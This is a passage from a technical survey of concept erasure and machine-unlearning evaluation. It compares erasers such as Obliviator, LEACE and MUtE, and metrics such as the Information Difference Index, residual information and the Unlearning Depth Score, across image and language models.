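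If the concept is correlated with the task, perfect erasure limits accuracy on the task. Among the nurses and surgeons of the previous section, 90% of the women and 10% of the men are nurses. If Z′ is independent of gender, any classifier that reads only Z′ must predict "nurse" at the same rate r for women and men. It then misclassifies at least |0.9 − r| of the women and |r − 0.1| of the men, and these two error rates average at least 40% whatever r is. So no classifier can be more than 60% accurate after perfect erasure, although occupation was fully readable before.

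### Nonlinear erasers

Akbari and colleagues measured what is lost when their eraser, Obliviator, removes nonlinear information. Obliviator uses the Hilbert–Schmidt Independence Criterion (HSIC), which adds up the squared covariances between functions of two variables, taken over a family of smooth functions. If the family is rich enough, the true HSIC between Z′ and C is zero only when they are independent.

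Obliviator trains a series of encoders, each of which lowers the HSIC between the new vectors and C while keeping the HSIC between the new vectors and the original ones high. If task labels are available, it also preserves the HSIC with those. Between encoders, it selects functions of the vectors that have no covariance with C but high covariance with the information to be kept.

On BERT's vectors for the biographies and two sets of tweets, Obliviator brought the accuracy of probes for gender or race close to chance. The best earlier methods stopped 8 to 14 points short. Occupation accuracy fell less with Llama's and DeepSeek's vectors than with BERT's. Akbari and colleagues suggest that the loss of accuracy from erasure reflects what the model has learned and is not necessarily inherent in the world. The example of the nurses and surgeons shows that part of the loss can be inherent, however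 good the model is.

Part of the cost also came from Obliviator. Simai and colleagues argue that HSIC is a good penalty for information about C but a poor measure of what to preserve, because rescaling a vector changes its HSIC with the original without changing its mutual information. They use a decoder instead. Their encoder produces Z′, and the decoder tries to reconstruct Z from Z′ and the true label:

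loss = average squared reconstruction error + λ · HSIC(Z′, C)

A larger λ puts more weight on erasure. This follows the derivation above, since perfect reconstruction would make H(Z|Z′,C) zero. Here are their approximate results for predicting occupation from the biographies, at similar levels of gender accuracy:

| Vectors from | Gender accuracy | Occupation accuracy with the decoder method | Occupation accuracy with Obliviator |
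|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 56% | 74% | 56–61% |
| GPT-2 | 58% | 70% | 56–65% |
| DeepSeek | 57% | 76% | 50–70% |
| Llama | 63% | 81% | 66–74% |

Before erasure, occupation accuracy was 80.5% for BERT, 84.8% for DeepSeek and 83.4% for Llama. Always guessing "male" predicts gender correctly 53.7% of the time, so the Llama vectors in the table still contain some information about gender. Each figure is the best of five runs, which makes all the methods look better than they typically are.

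Their theory guarantees removal only if reconstruction is perfect and Z′ is independent of C, and training may achieve neither. It also assumes that the concept is independent of everything else worth keeping, which is false for gender and occupation. In a simulation, they gradually tied a four-valued concept to one of three hidden numbers. Probes for the concept stayed near chance and only the tied number became harder to recover, which is how an eraser should fail when the independence assumption is wrong.

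Simai and colleagues then tested their erased vectors with three new families of probes. On the biographies, a four-layer network predicted gender correctly 55.6% of the time, a support vector machine 54.3%, and a nearest-neighbour classifier 56.8%. These scores are 0.6 to 3.1 points above the 53.7% base rate, and the highest implies only that at least about 0.01 bits of information about gender remained. The probes ranked differently on tweets labelled by whether they mention another user, where the concept was the author's race, approximated by dialect, and the base rate was 50.1%. The nearest-neighbour classifier scored 57.3% on these tweets but the network only 52.9%, so testing with the network alone would have missed most of the leakage.

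They also tested independence without a probe, using a permutation test that compares the HSIC of the real data with its HSIC after shuffling the labels. At the 5% level, about 1 test in 20 should reject independence by chance. With 1,000 tweets per test, none of 20 tests rejected it, but with 5,000 tweets, 13 of 20 did. On a second set of tweets, where all three probe families were within one point of the base rate, 10 of 20 tests rejected independence with 5,000 tweets. So the method made the concept much harder to detect but did not achieve I(Z′;C) = 0 on either set of tweets.

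*MUtE* tries to match the classes' distributions directly. It repeatedly rotates the vectors and then reshapes the distribution of each activation into a bell curve, using a separate reshaping for each class. Every step is reversible within a class, so in theory only the class is lost. To erase the concept from a new vector, the method must first predict the vector's class, and a wrong prediction leads to the wrong reshaping. When the classes overlap, these errors prevent the distributions from converging exactly.

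In MUtE's experiments, the probes' accuracy at predicting the erased concept fell to about the base rate. Accuracy at predicting occupation from BERT representations of biographies fell from 80.0% to 70.2% with MUtE, and to 51.2% with KRaM. On tweets, KRaM preserved slightly more task accuracy than MUtE (73.1% against 71.0%). The probes were standard scikit-learn neural networks, and Simai and colleagues warn that the small networks common in this research underestimate leakage.

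### Concepts that remain within each task class

An eraser can pass tests on the whole dataset and still leave the concept detectable among people with the same task label. In the example of nurses and surgeons, Z′ could be a single label that reaches the 60% limit. Out of 100 women, 50 of the 90 nurses get the label "nurse" and everyone else gets "surgeon". Out of 100 men, all 10 nurses and 40 of the 90 surgeons get the label "nurse", and the rest get "surgeon". Half of each gender gets each label, so I(Z′;C) = 0. But every male nurse is labeled "nurse", so a nurse labeled "surgeon" must be a woman. If Y is the true occupation, I(Z′;C|Y) is 0.08 bits.

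He and colleagues prove that this conflict is unavoidable when a yes-or-no concept and a yes-or-no task are correlated. Let q be the share of inputs with Y = 1. For each task class y, let m_y be the average erased vector and ρ_y the share of inputs with the concept. Then

Cov(Z′,C) = (1 − q) · Cov(Z′,C|Y=0) + q · Cov(Z′,C|Y=1) + q(1 − q)(m₁ − m₀)(ρ₁ − ρ₀)

Linear guardedness makes the left side zero. If the concept and task are correlated, ρ₁ − ρ₀ is not zero, and if a linear classifier can still use Z′ for the task, m₁ − m₀ is not zero. When both hold, a covariance within at least one task class must cancel the last term, and a linear probe can use that covariance to predict the concept. Full independence leads to the same conflict. If Z′ is independent of the concept but still informative about the task, it must carry information about the concept once the task label is known.

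One realistic case used 19,237 chest X-rays. The task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the concept was whether the patient had a chest tube, which reveals past treatment. About 88% of the images with a tube showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without. The diagnosis alone therefore identifies tubes with an AUROC of 0.886.

After LEACE, an attacker still detected tubes among patients with the same diagnosis, where the diagnosis is no help, with an AUROC of 0.771, down from 0.870 before erasure. A common audit would approve this release anyway, because an attacker who saw only the erased vectors scored 0.804, which is worse than the diagnosis alone. LEACE also lowered a linear classifier's AUROC for collapsed lungs from 0.907 to 0.731, and made collapsed lungs harder to detect in patients with a tube than in untreated patients.

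He and colleagues propose a variant, TC-LEACE, that equalises the averages within each task class instead of across the whole dataset. It raised the linear classifier's AUROC to 0.865 with about the same leakage within classes (0.767). It does not provide linear guardedness over the whole dataset, which is reasonable if recipients may know the diagnosis anyway. Neither version stops nonlinear attackers. In the experiments with faces, where most correlations were weak, LEACE left 91.5% to 97.3% of the leakage within classes, and TC-LEACE's benefit to the linear classifier was not statistically significant across all pairs of attributes.

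Erasers that need the true label of every vector can also add information about the concept. *LEACE* includes such a version, Oracle LEACE, which for a yes-or-no concept shifts each group's average to the overall average. Suppose Z is +1 for nurses and −1 for surgeons, and averages 0.8 for women and −0.8 for men. The shift puts female nurses at 0.2, female surgeons at −1.8, male nurses at 1.8 and male surgeons at −0.2. Both genders now average zero, but each of the four values belongs to only one gender, so the information about gender has risen from 0.531 bits to 1 bit. This does not violate the data-processing inequality, because the eraser used the gender labels as well as Z. On the X-rays, a published method that works in the same way raised a neural-network attacker's AUROC within diagnosis classes by 0.066 to 0.142 compared with the original vectors.

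### What each test reports

The table compares the tests on three cases in which a balanced yes-or-no concept is still fully present. The first is the exclusive-or code. In the second, Z holds two copies of C, and an edit has ablated the one the model uses. In the third, a linear probe could read C from Z, and an edit has rearranged the activations in a fixed but arbitrary order that the later layers cannot use. The mutual information figures are true values, which an estimator might miss, and the probes are newly trained after each edit.

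| Case | Mutual information | Linear probe | Strong probe | Ablation, judged by the model's behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusive-or code | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit | No effect if it deletes only what linear probes find; accuracy falls to chance if it deletes an activation that the model needs |
| Two copies, with the used one ablated | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit | Accuracy on the concept falls to chance, although an outsider can still read it |
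| Rearranged activations | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit | Accuracy falls to chance on the concept and on unrelated tasks |

In the rearranged case, a probe trained before the edit would also fail, because C would no longer be encoded where the probe was trained to read it. Testing the model on unrelated tasks helps distinguish general damage from an effect on one concept.

*Testing Concept Ablation Algorithms* describes a similar problem in a real vision model. The test images varied independently in layout, shape and type of stroke. Removing one direction with INLP, the repeated projection used in amnesic probing, lowered the probe's accuracy on the chosen concept, but the network still classified the images well. Removing more directions damaged all three concepts. One direction may have been too few for layout and shape. Each had three values, and the averages of three classes can differ along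 two directions.

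## Testing whether a model has unlearned

An eraser changes vectors after a network has computed them, but a request to delete someone's data applies to the network itself, because its weights may still reflect what it learned from that data. Unlearning methods start with a trained model, a forget set of examples whose influence should disappear, and a retain set with the rest of the training data. The surest method is to train a new model from scratch on the retain set. *An Information Theoretic Evaluation Metric for Strong Unlearning* (Jeon, Jeung and colleagues, 2024) reports that this took more than 44 hours on ImageNet, a collection of 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes, while methods that adjust the existing model took between 1.4 and 13 hours.

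Researchers usually judge these faster methods by the model's outputs. Accuracy should fall on the forget set but not on other data. A membership inference attack, which predicts from a model's outputs whether an example was in its training data, should be no more accurate than it would be against a retrained model.

### Passing the output tests in six seconds

Jeon and colleagues showed that these tests prove little. They trained ResNet-18, an image classifier, on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training pictures in ten classes, and then tried to make it forget one class. They froze every layer except the last, which turns the final representation into a score for each class. They trained this last layer to copy the original model's outputs, but with the forgotten class's score set to minus infinity.

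This took 6.2 seconds, while the five published methods used for comparison took 30 to 60 times as long. The model then misclassified every image in the forget set, as a retrained model does. Of the six methods, this one came closest to the retrained model under a membership inference attack and second closest in its output probabilities. But every representation Z below the last layer was unchanged, so I(Z;C) was also unchanged for any concept C.

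Yong, Ong and Chan (2026) prove in *Erased, but Not Gone* that a model can produce exactly the same outputs as a retrained model even though its representations are distributed differently. For example, doubling every activation in the retrained model's final representation and halving the output weights changes the representations but not the outputs. Because doubling is reversible, the resulting model contains no more information about the forgotten data than the retrained one. A difference in representations therefore does not by itself show that a model has failed to forget.

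Jeon and colleagues looked for the information more directly. They replaced each unlearned network's last layer with a randomly initialised one and trained only that layer on 2% of the data (1,000 images). Networks unlearned with three published methods (Bad-T, SALUN and RL) then recognised more than 82% of new images from the forgotten class, compared with at most 41% for a retrained network.

### The Information Difference Index

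To put a number on what remains, Jeon and colleagues estimate mutual information at several layers. The label C is "yes" if an image belongs to the forget set and "no" otherwise. The calculation has four steps:

1. Freeze the network up to a chosen layer, and run forgotten and retained images through it to get Z.
2. Train a critic to match these vectors to their labels, and estimate I(Z;C) with InfoNCE. (InfoNCE's ceiling of log₂ K bits hardly matters here, because a yes-or-no label has at most 1 bit.)
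3. Subtract the same estimate for a retrained model, and add up the differences over the layers.
4. Divide the total by the corresponding total for the original model.

In symbols,

ID(model) = Σ over layers of [ I(Z_model;C) − I(Z_retrained;C) ]
IDI = ID(unlearned) / ID(original)

Suppose the estimates at two layers are 0.46 and 0.46 bits for the original model, 0.40 and 0.30 for the retrained one, and 0.43 and 0.38 for the unlearned one. Summed over the two layers, the original model exceeds the retrained one by 0.06 + 0.16 = 0.22 bits, and the unlearned model exceeds it by 0.03 + 0.08 = 0.11 bits. The Information Difference Index (IDI) is the second sum divided by the first, 0.11 / 0.22 = 0.5. A score of 1 means the forgotten class is as easy to detect as in the original model, and 0 means it is as hard to detect as in the retrained one. A negative score means the method removed more information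 about the class than retraining would have.

For ResNet-18, Jeon and colleagues use only the last two blocks of layers, since the original and retrained models hardly differ before that. These are some of their results:

| Method | What it does | IDI, one class of CIFAR-10 | IDI, five classes of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad-T | Trains the model to imitate a good and a bad teacher network | 1.014 | 1.152 |
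| SALUN | Trains the most relevant weights, using random labels | 0.936 | 0.343 |
| RL | Trains on the forgotten images with random labels | 0.830 | 1.002 |
| Fine-tuning | Continues training on the retained images | 0.671 | 0.102 |
| SCRUB | Imitates the original model on retained images and moves away from it on forgotten ones | −0.056 | 0.517 |
| EU-10 | Retrains the last ten layers from scratch | −0.349 | −0.051 |
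| COLA | Packs the retained images of each class into tight clusters, then trains the whole network on retained images | 0.010 | 0.040 |

The IDI is consistent with the experiment on new last layers, in which Bad-T, SALUN and RL left the forgotten class easy to recover. It also detects failures that do not show up in the output tests. On ImageNet, a method that fine-tunes only the last five layers scored 10.21 on a membership inference attack, close to the retrained model's 9.41, but its IDI was 0.701.

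The scores vary a lot between datasets, so they describe a method only in the setting tested. A low score can also be a sign that unlearning damaged the model. EU-10's test accuracy on ImageNet was 65.8%, compared with 75.9% for the retrained model, and Jeon and colleagues warn against using the index alone. COLA kept its accuracy at 76.2%, but the same researchers designed both COLA and the index, so other researchers' results are a better test of COLA.

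In *Erase at the Core*, Lee, Kim and Kim (2026) removed 100 random ImageNet classes instead of five, and COLA's IDI was 0.867. Jeon and colleagues had already found that many methods score worse with more classes to forget, although COLA had still scored well in their tests. The two groups may also have used different settings. Lee, Kim and Kim's own method, which pushes forgotten images towards retained ones at several layers, scored 0.051.

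### Why the reference is a retrained model

Concept erasure aims for I(Z;C) = 0, but unlearning should not, because a network that has never seen a truck still responds to wheels and windows, which it learned from cars. This is why a new last layer could recognise up to 41% of the forgotten class in a network retrained without that class. When Jeon and colleagues trained an attack on activations to detect forgotten images in CIFAR-10, it succeeded 94.9% of the time even against the retrained model. Forcing I(Z;C) to zero would remove features that the network legitimately learned from other data.

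The same applies to text. Suppose a newspaper withdraws an article, but another article in the retain set contains the same facts. A model retrained on the retain set would still encode them. *Forgetting-MarI* (2025) therefore tries to remove only marginal information, which it defines to be zero when the forget set adds nothing to the retain set. For unlearning a feature, such as gender, *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) instead requires the released representation to be independent of the feature, which is the same standard as full concept erasure.

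The label also has to fit the data. If the forget set is a random sample from every class, an image's content does not indicate whether it belongs to the set. In that case, Jeon and colleagues take C to be the image's class and measure I(Z;C) on the forgotten images alone. I(Z;C) should be higher for the original model than for the retrained one, because the original learned these images' labels in training.

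A retrained model is often unavailable, since avoiding the cost of retraining is the point of these methods. Jeon and colleagues suggest using some other unlearned model as the reference. If S is a model's summed estimate, the index is

IDI = (S_unlearned − S_reference) / (S_original − S_reference)

As long as the original model scores above the reference, the index rises with S_unlearned, so changing the reference can't change the ranking. It does change which score gives an index of zero. COLA's index on CIFAR-10 rises from 0.010 to 0.266 if EU-10 is the reference.

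Even a real retrained model is only one possible reference. Yong and colleagues retrained ten models with different random seeds and compared their representations of the forgotten images using centred kernel alignment (CKA), which measures how similarly two networks arrange the same inputs. A CKA of 1 means the arrangements are the same up to rotation and scale. An eleventh retrained model had an average CKA of only 0.800 with those ten. Yong and colleagues therefore count an unlearned model as inconsistent with retraining only if it falls outside the range seen among retrained models, and they do not take falling inside that range as proof of forgetting.

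### What the index measures

The index cannot be measuring the true mutual information, I(Z;C). If every image gets a different vector, as seems likely with thousands of continuous activations, I(Z;C) is the same for the original, unlearned and retrained models, and the index would be zero divided by zero.

The score has a sensible value because the critic is limited. To measure layer 5, for example, Jeon and colleagues take the layers after it, reset their weights, add a linear layer and train the result as the critic. This makes the score a form of usable information in which the family V consists of networks built like the rest of the model. A test with an untrained network supports this reading. Random weights don't necessarily destroy information about the image, but the untrained network's IDI was −1.281 on CIFAR-10, far below the retrained model's 0, because it lacked information in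 a form that the critic could learn to extract.

The critic also gets smaller with depth because fewer of the network's layers remain, and at the last layer of the part being tested it is only the added linear layer. The estimates fall from layer to layer. Jeon and colleagues attribute this to the network discarding information, but some of the fall may come from the weaker critics. The comparison between models is still fair because all of them are tested with the same critic at the same layer, but an outsider with a stronger critic might recover information that the index misses.

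### Conflicting verdicts on the same image methods

Yong and colleagues tested SCRUB on a ResNet-18 unlearning one class of CIFAR-10, the setting where it had scored almost perfectly on the index. After SCRUB, the network's representations of the forgotten images had a similarity of 0.517 to those of the retrained models, compared with 0.580 for the original model. By this measure, SCRUB had moved the network away from the retrained models.

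The two results are compatible, because CKA compares arrangements and the index compares how well a critic can pick out the forgotten class. A network can rearrange its inputs without making that class easier to detect. But Jeon and colleagues' attack on activations also casts doubt on SCRUB's good score. It detected forgotten images 99.4% of the time after SCRUB, which is closer to its rate for the original model (99.98%) than for the retrained one (94.9%). This evidence is not strong, because the attack gave erratic results on CIFAR-100, the 100-class version of the dataset.

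CKA and the index also disagreed when Lee, Kim and Kim removed 100 ImageNet classes. They used CKA to measure each model's similarity to the original model, and the retrained model scored 86 out of 100. COLA scored 89, close to the retrained model, but its IDI was close to the original model's. RL scored only 3 because it had wrecked the network, whose accuracy on the retained classes was 9%, yet its IDI was 0.508. *Erase at the Core* treats lower similarity to the original as better, but the retrained model's score of 86 suggests that successful unlearning need not change a network's representations much.

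### Unlearned and residual information in language models

Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026), in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, compare a language model before and after unlearning. Their main test uses TOFU, a benchmark in which a model first learns about 200 fictitious authors and then has to forget some of them. C records whether a text belongs to the forget set. They split the information that the original model's representation, Z_o, contains about C into two parts:

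I(Z_o;C) = unlearned information + residual information

Information about C in the original model's representation, Z_o, is residual if it is also available from the unlearned model's representation, Z_u, and unlearned if it is not. To estimate the residual information, two logistic regressions are trained to predict C, one from each model's final hidden layer, and are penalised for giving different probabilities for the same text. The estimate is H(C) minus their average loss. Subtracting it from I(Z_o;C) gives the unlearned information.

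For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, gradient ascent, which raises the loss on the forget set, left 0.41 bits of residual information. RMU, which pushes the hidden states for forgotten text towards a random vector, left 0.08 bits. A model retrained without the forget set had 0.002 bits. Output tests sometimes gave a different ranking. For a Gemma model, NPO scored well above RMU on a standard output test (0.73 against 0.56), but NPO left 0.23 bits and RMU only 0.07.

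Residual information also correlated with how successfully known attacks could restore the forgotten knowledge. The correlations ranged from 0.45 to 0.71 across three model families and two kinds of attack, compared with 0.24 to 0.51 for a membership inference score.

However, logistic regression can miss a lot of information. Suppose the original model stores C in one activation, and unlearning turns this into an exclusive-or code across two activations. Logistic regression can't detect C in the new code, and because the two regressions have to agree, the estimated residual information is 0. The method would count the full bit as unlearned, although a stronger probe could still recover it. The estimate also ignores information that is in earlier layers but not in the final layer. Goel and colleagues point out that a lower bound is still useful to an auditor, since a high score is enough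 to fail a model. They also suggest that a score near zero could certify unlearning, but a lower bound near zero doesn't rule out a large amount of residual information.

The same caution applies to the retrained model's near-zero score. A question about a fictitious author usually contains the author's name, and the name determines whether the question belongs to the forget set. If a language model's vectors identify the prompt, as Nikolaou and colleagues proved, then the true information about C is high even in a model that was never trained on text about the author. The score of 0.002 bits can only mean that these two regressions found almost none of that information.

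The estimates are also inconsistent. All the methods start from the same original model, so the unlearned and residual parts should add up to the same I(Z_o;C) each time. For the Llama model, the sums range from 0.63 bits with gradient ascent to 0.89 with RMU, so at least some of the estimates must be off by a tenth of a bit or more, which is larger than RMU's entire residual score.

### Outputs that leak nothing and hidden states that leak a lot

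In *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026) analyse mathematically how a concept can remain in a model without affecting its outputs. A language model's output layer gives every possible next word a score, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. Adding the same number to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. So if moving Z along some direction v raises all the scores equally, nothing the model stores along v can affect its output.

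They call v ε-insensitive if a step of length 1 along it changes every score by the same amount, to within ε. They then split the representation into

Z = overall average + (μ_C + noise) · v + everything else

where μ_C is the average position along v for inputs with concept value C, and the noise has variance τ². Their theorem gives two bounds, in nats:

I(Z;C) ≥ ½ ln(1 + N(μ_C)/τ²)
I(W;C|X) ≤ ε² · Var(μ_C)

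W is the next word and X is the text so far. N(μ_C), the entropy power, measures how spread out μ_C is, and equals its variance if μ_C is normally distributed. The lower bound uses only Z's position along v, which can't contain more information about C than Z does. The upper bound holds because changing the concept moves Z along v, which changes the scores by at most ε times the distance moved, apart from a shift common to all of them. This limits how much the output probabilities can change.

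For example, if μ_C is normally distributed with variance 15 and the noise has variance 1, the hidden state contains at least 2 bits of information about the concept. With ε = 0.01, the output contains at most 0.0015 nats, or about 0.002 bits, and with ε = 0 it contains none. The amount in the hidden state depends on the body of the network and the amount in the output depends on the output layer, so an unlearning method can reduce the information in the output without changing the hidden state.

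Only the upper bound is conditional on the text so far, so the two bounds apply to slightly different quantities. In an ordinary language model, the text X determines Z, so Z adds no information about C once X is known. The theorem also assumes that the noise is independent of the text, which can't be true if the text determines Z. Both problems can be avoided by not conditioning on X. The same proof then bounds I(W;C), as long as the noise and "everything else" are independent of the concept.

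The lower bound is also useless when a concept has only a few possible values, because μ_C then has only a few possible values too, and its entropy power is zero. For a yes-or-no concept, the network that Jeon and colleagues changed in 6.2 seconds is still the simplest evidence that Z can contain information the outputs don't show.

### Reading the forgotten answers out of hidden states

Reisizadeh and colleagues also tested real models by training a new output layer for each hidden layer. They call each new layer a generative probe because it generates an answer word by word instead of choosing a label. They start each probe as a copy of the unlearned model's output layer, train it on 80% of the questions about the forgotten material, and test it on the other 20%.

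On one question, about the year Paul O'Grady hosted a party for Elton John, the models produced by three different unlearning methods answered 2004, 2001 and 2000. Generative probes on layer 28 of the same models all gave the correct answer, 2005. On a benchmark of news articles, all the methods reduced word-for-word copying in the outputs to a low level, but the probes recovered a significant amount of the text from several layers.

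Linear and generative probes disagree most clearly about RMU. When its developers tested it on multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge, linear probes performed poorly at every layer, which suggested that the model had forgotten the knowledge. RMU also did best on the usual output test in Reisizadeh and colleagues' experiments with the biology questions, lowering accuracy to 31.2%, compared with 41.6% for SimNPO (a simplified version of NPO) and 42.5% for NPO. But the generative probes recovered more from the RMU model than from the other two. This is possible because a small change can disrupt the ranking of four options without preventing a decoder from writing the answer.

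A generative probe can also learn some answers from its training data rather than from the model. It trains on 80% of the questions, which teaches it what kinds of answers to expect, and questions about the same author may appear in both the training and test sets. Reisizadeh and colleagues compare the probes with the models' own outputs and with the original model. A model retrained without the forgotten data would be a better control, because anything a probe got right on it could not come from the model having seen that data.

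They then built an unlearning method, PARS, that trains a model to make such probes fail. As with adversarial erasure, there is no guarantee that a different probe will also fail. PARS made the knowledge somewhat harder to restore. After brief further training on some of the forgotten news articles, a measure of word-for-word copying was 26.8 for PARS and 41.3 for SAM, a method designed to resist this kind of recovery. But when they drew 64 random answers to each TOFU question, the leakage score was still 73.7, compared with 84.3 before unlearning.

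### Patching hidden states into the original model

The tests so far measure what a newly trained reader can extract. In *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, Lee, Kim and Jo (2026) instead use the original model as the reader, since it already encodes the facts and can express them. They copy hidden states from another model into the original model and measure how much this lowers the log-probability of the correct answer, such as an author's name.

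In the first stage, the hidden states come from a retrained model. The drop at layer l, written Δ₁(l), measures how much the original model relies on knowledge in that layer that the retrained model lacks. In the second stage, the states come from the unlearned model, which gives a drop of Δ₂(l). The Unlearning Depth Score averages the ratio of the two over layers, giving more weight to those with a larger first drop:

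score = Σ Δ₁(l) · [Δ₂(l)/Δ₁(l), limited to between 0 and 1] / Σ Δ₁(l)

The sums include only layers where Δ₁ is above 0.05. The score is 1 if the unlearned model's states harm the answer as much as the retrained model's do, and 0 if they do no harm, which means the knowledge is still there.

Lee, Kim and Jo checked the scale by retraining a Llama model with 1 billion parameters without 10%, 50% or all of the forget set. The depth scores were 0.153, 0.496 and 1. They also compared 20 measures on 30 models that had trained on the forget set and 30 that had not. The depth score separated the two groups best, with an AUROC of 0.971, and the best threshold was 0.77. The logit lens, which reads hidden states directly through the original output layer, had an AUROC of 0.927, and CKA had 0.648.

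The logit lens can overstate how much a model has forgotten. In one example, a model was trained to prefer "I don't know" to the real answers so that it would forget that an author wrote historical fiction. The logit lens gave an erasure score of 0.801, but the depth score was only 0.209. Unlearning had changed how the middle layers encoded the fact, so the output layer could no longer decode it from them, but the original model's remaining layers still could.

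Those layers can also miss knowledge that is still present. If unlearning had only rearranged the activations, as in the previous section's example, the score would be close to 1, even though a newly trained probe could recover everything. A low depth score is therefore good evidence that knowledge remains, but a high one might mean either that the knowledge was erased or that the activations were rearranged.

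A model's average score can also hide large differences between facts. Another model trained to say "I don't know" had an average of 0.076, but its score was 0.624 for yes-or-no questions and below 0.05 for every other kind, such as names and book titles.

### Comparing the tests on language models

The following table compares four methods on TOFU, all applied to Llama models with about 1 billion parameters. GradDiff raises the loss on the forget set while lowering it on the retain set, and NPO trains the model with the forget-set answers as negative examples. Each research group trained its own models, so small differences may not mean much.

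| Method | Residual information in bits (lower is better) | Unlearning Depth Score (higher is better) | Leakage in 64 sampled answers (84.3 before unlearning) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | 0.24 | 0.515 | 80.5 |
| NPO | 0.19 | 0.619 | 75.9 |
| SimNPO | 0.18 | 0.739 | 76.4 |
| RMU | 0.08 | 0.667 | 96.7 |

Among SimNPO, NPO and GradDiff, residual information and the depth score both rank SimNPO first, NPO second and GradDiff third. The two measures differ on the fourth method, RMU, which has by far the least residual information but only the second-best depth score. RMU also leaked more in sampled answers than the original model did. All four methods have depth scores below the dividing line of 0.77, so by that measure none of them had erased the knowledge.

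Differences in the labels explain part of this. Goel and colleagues test whether Z reveals that a text belongs to the forget set, while the other two columns are about the facts in the texts. A model could represent forgotten authors like any other authors and still encode what they wrote. RMU's low residual score is still surprising. RMU pushes the states for forgotten texts towards one random vector and leaves other texts alone, which should make membership in the forget set easier to detect, at least at the layer where RMU does this. Goel and colleagues measured only the final layer, so repeating their test at RMU's target layer would be a good way to check whether the information is gone.
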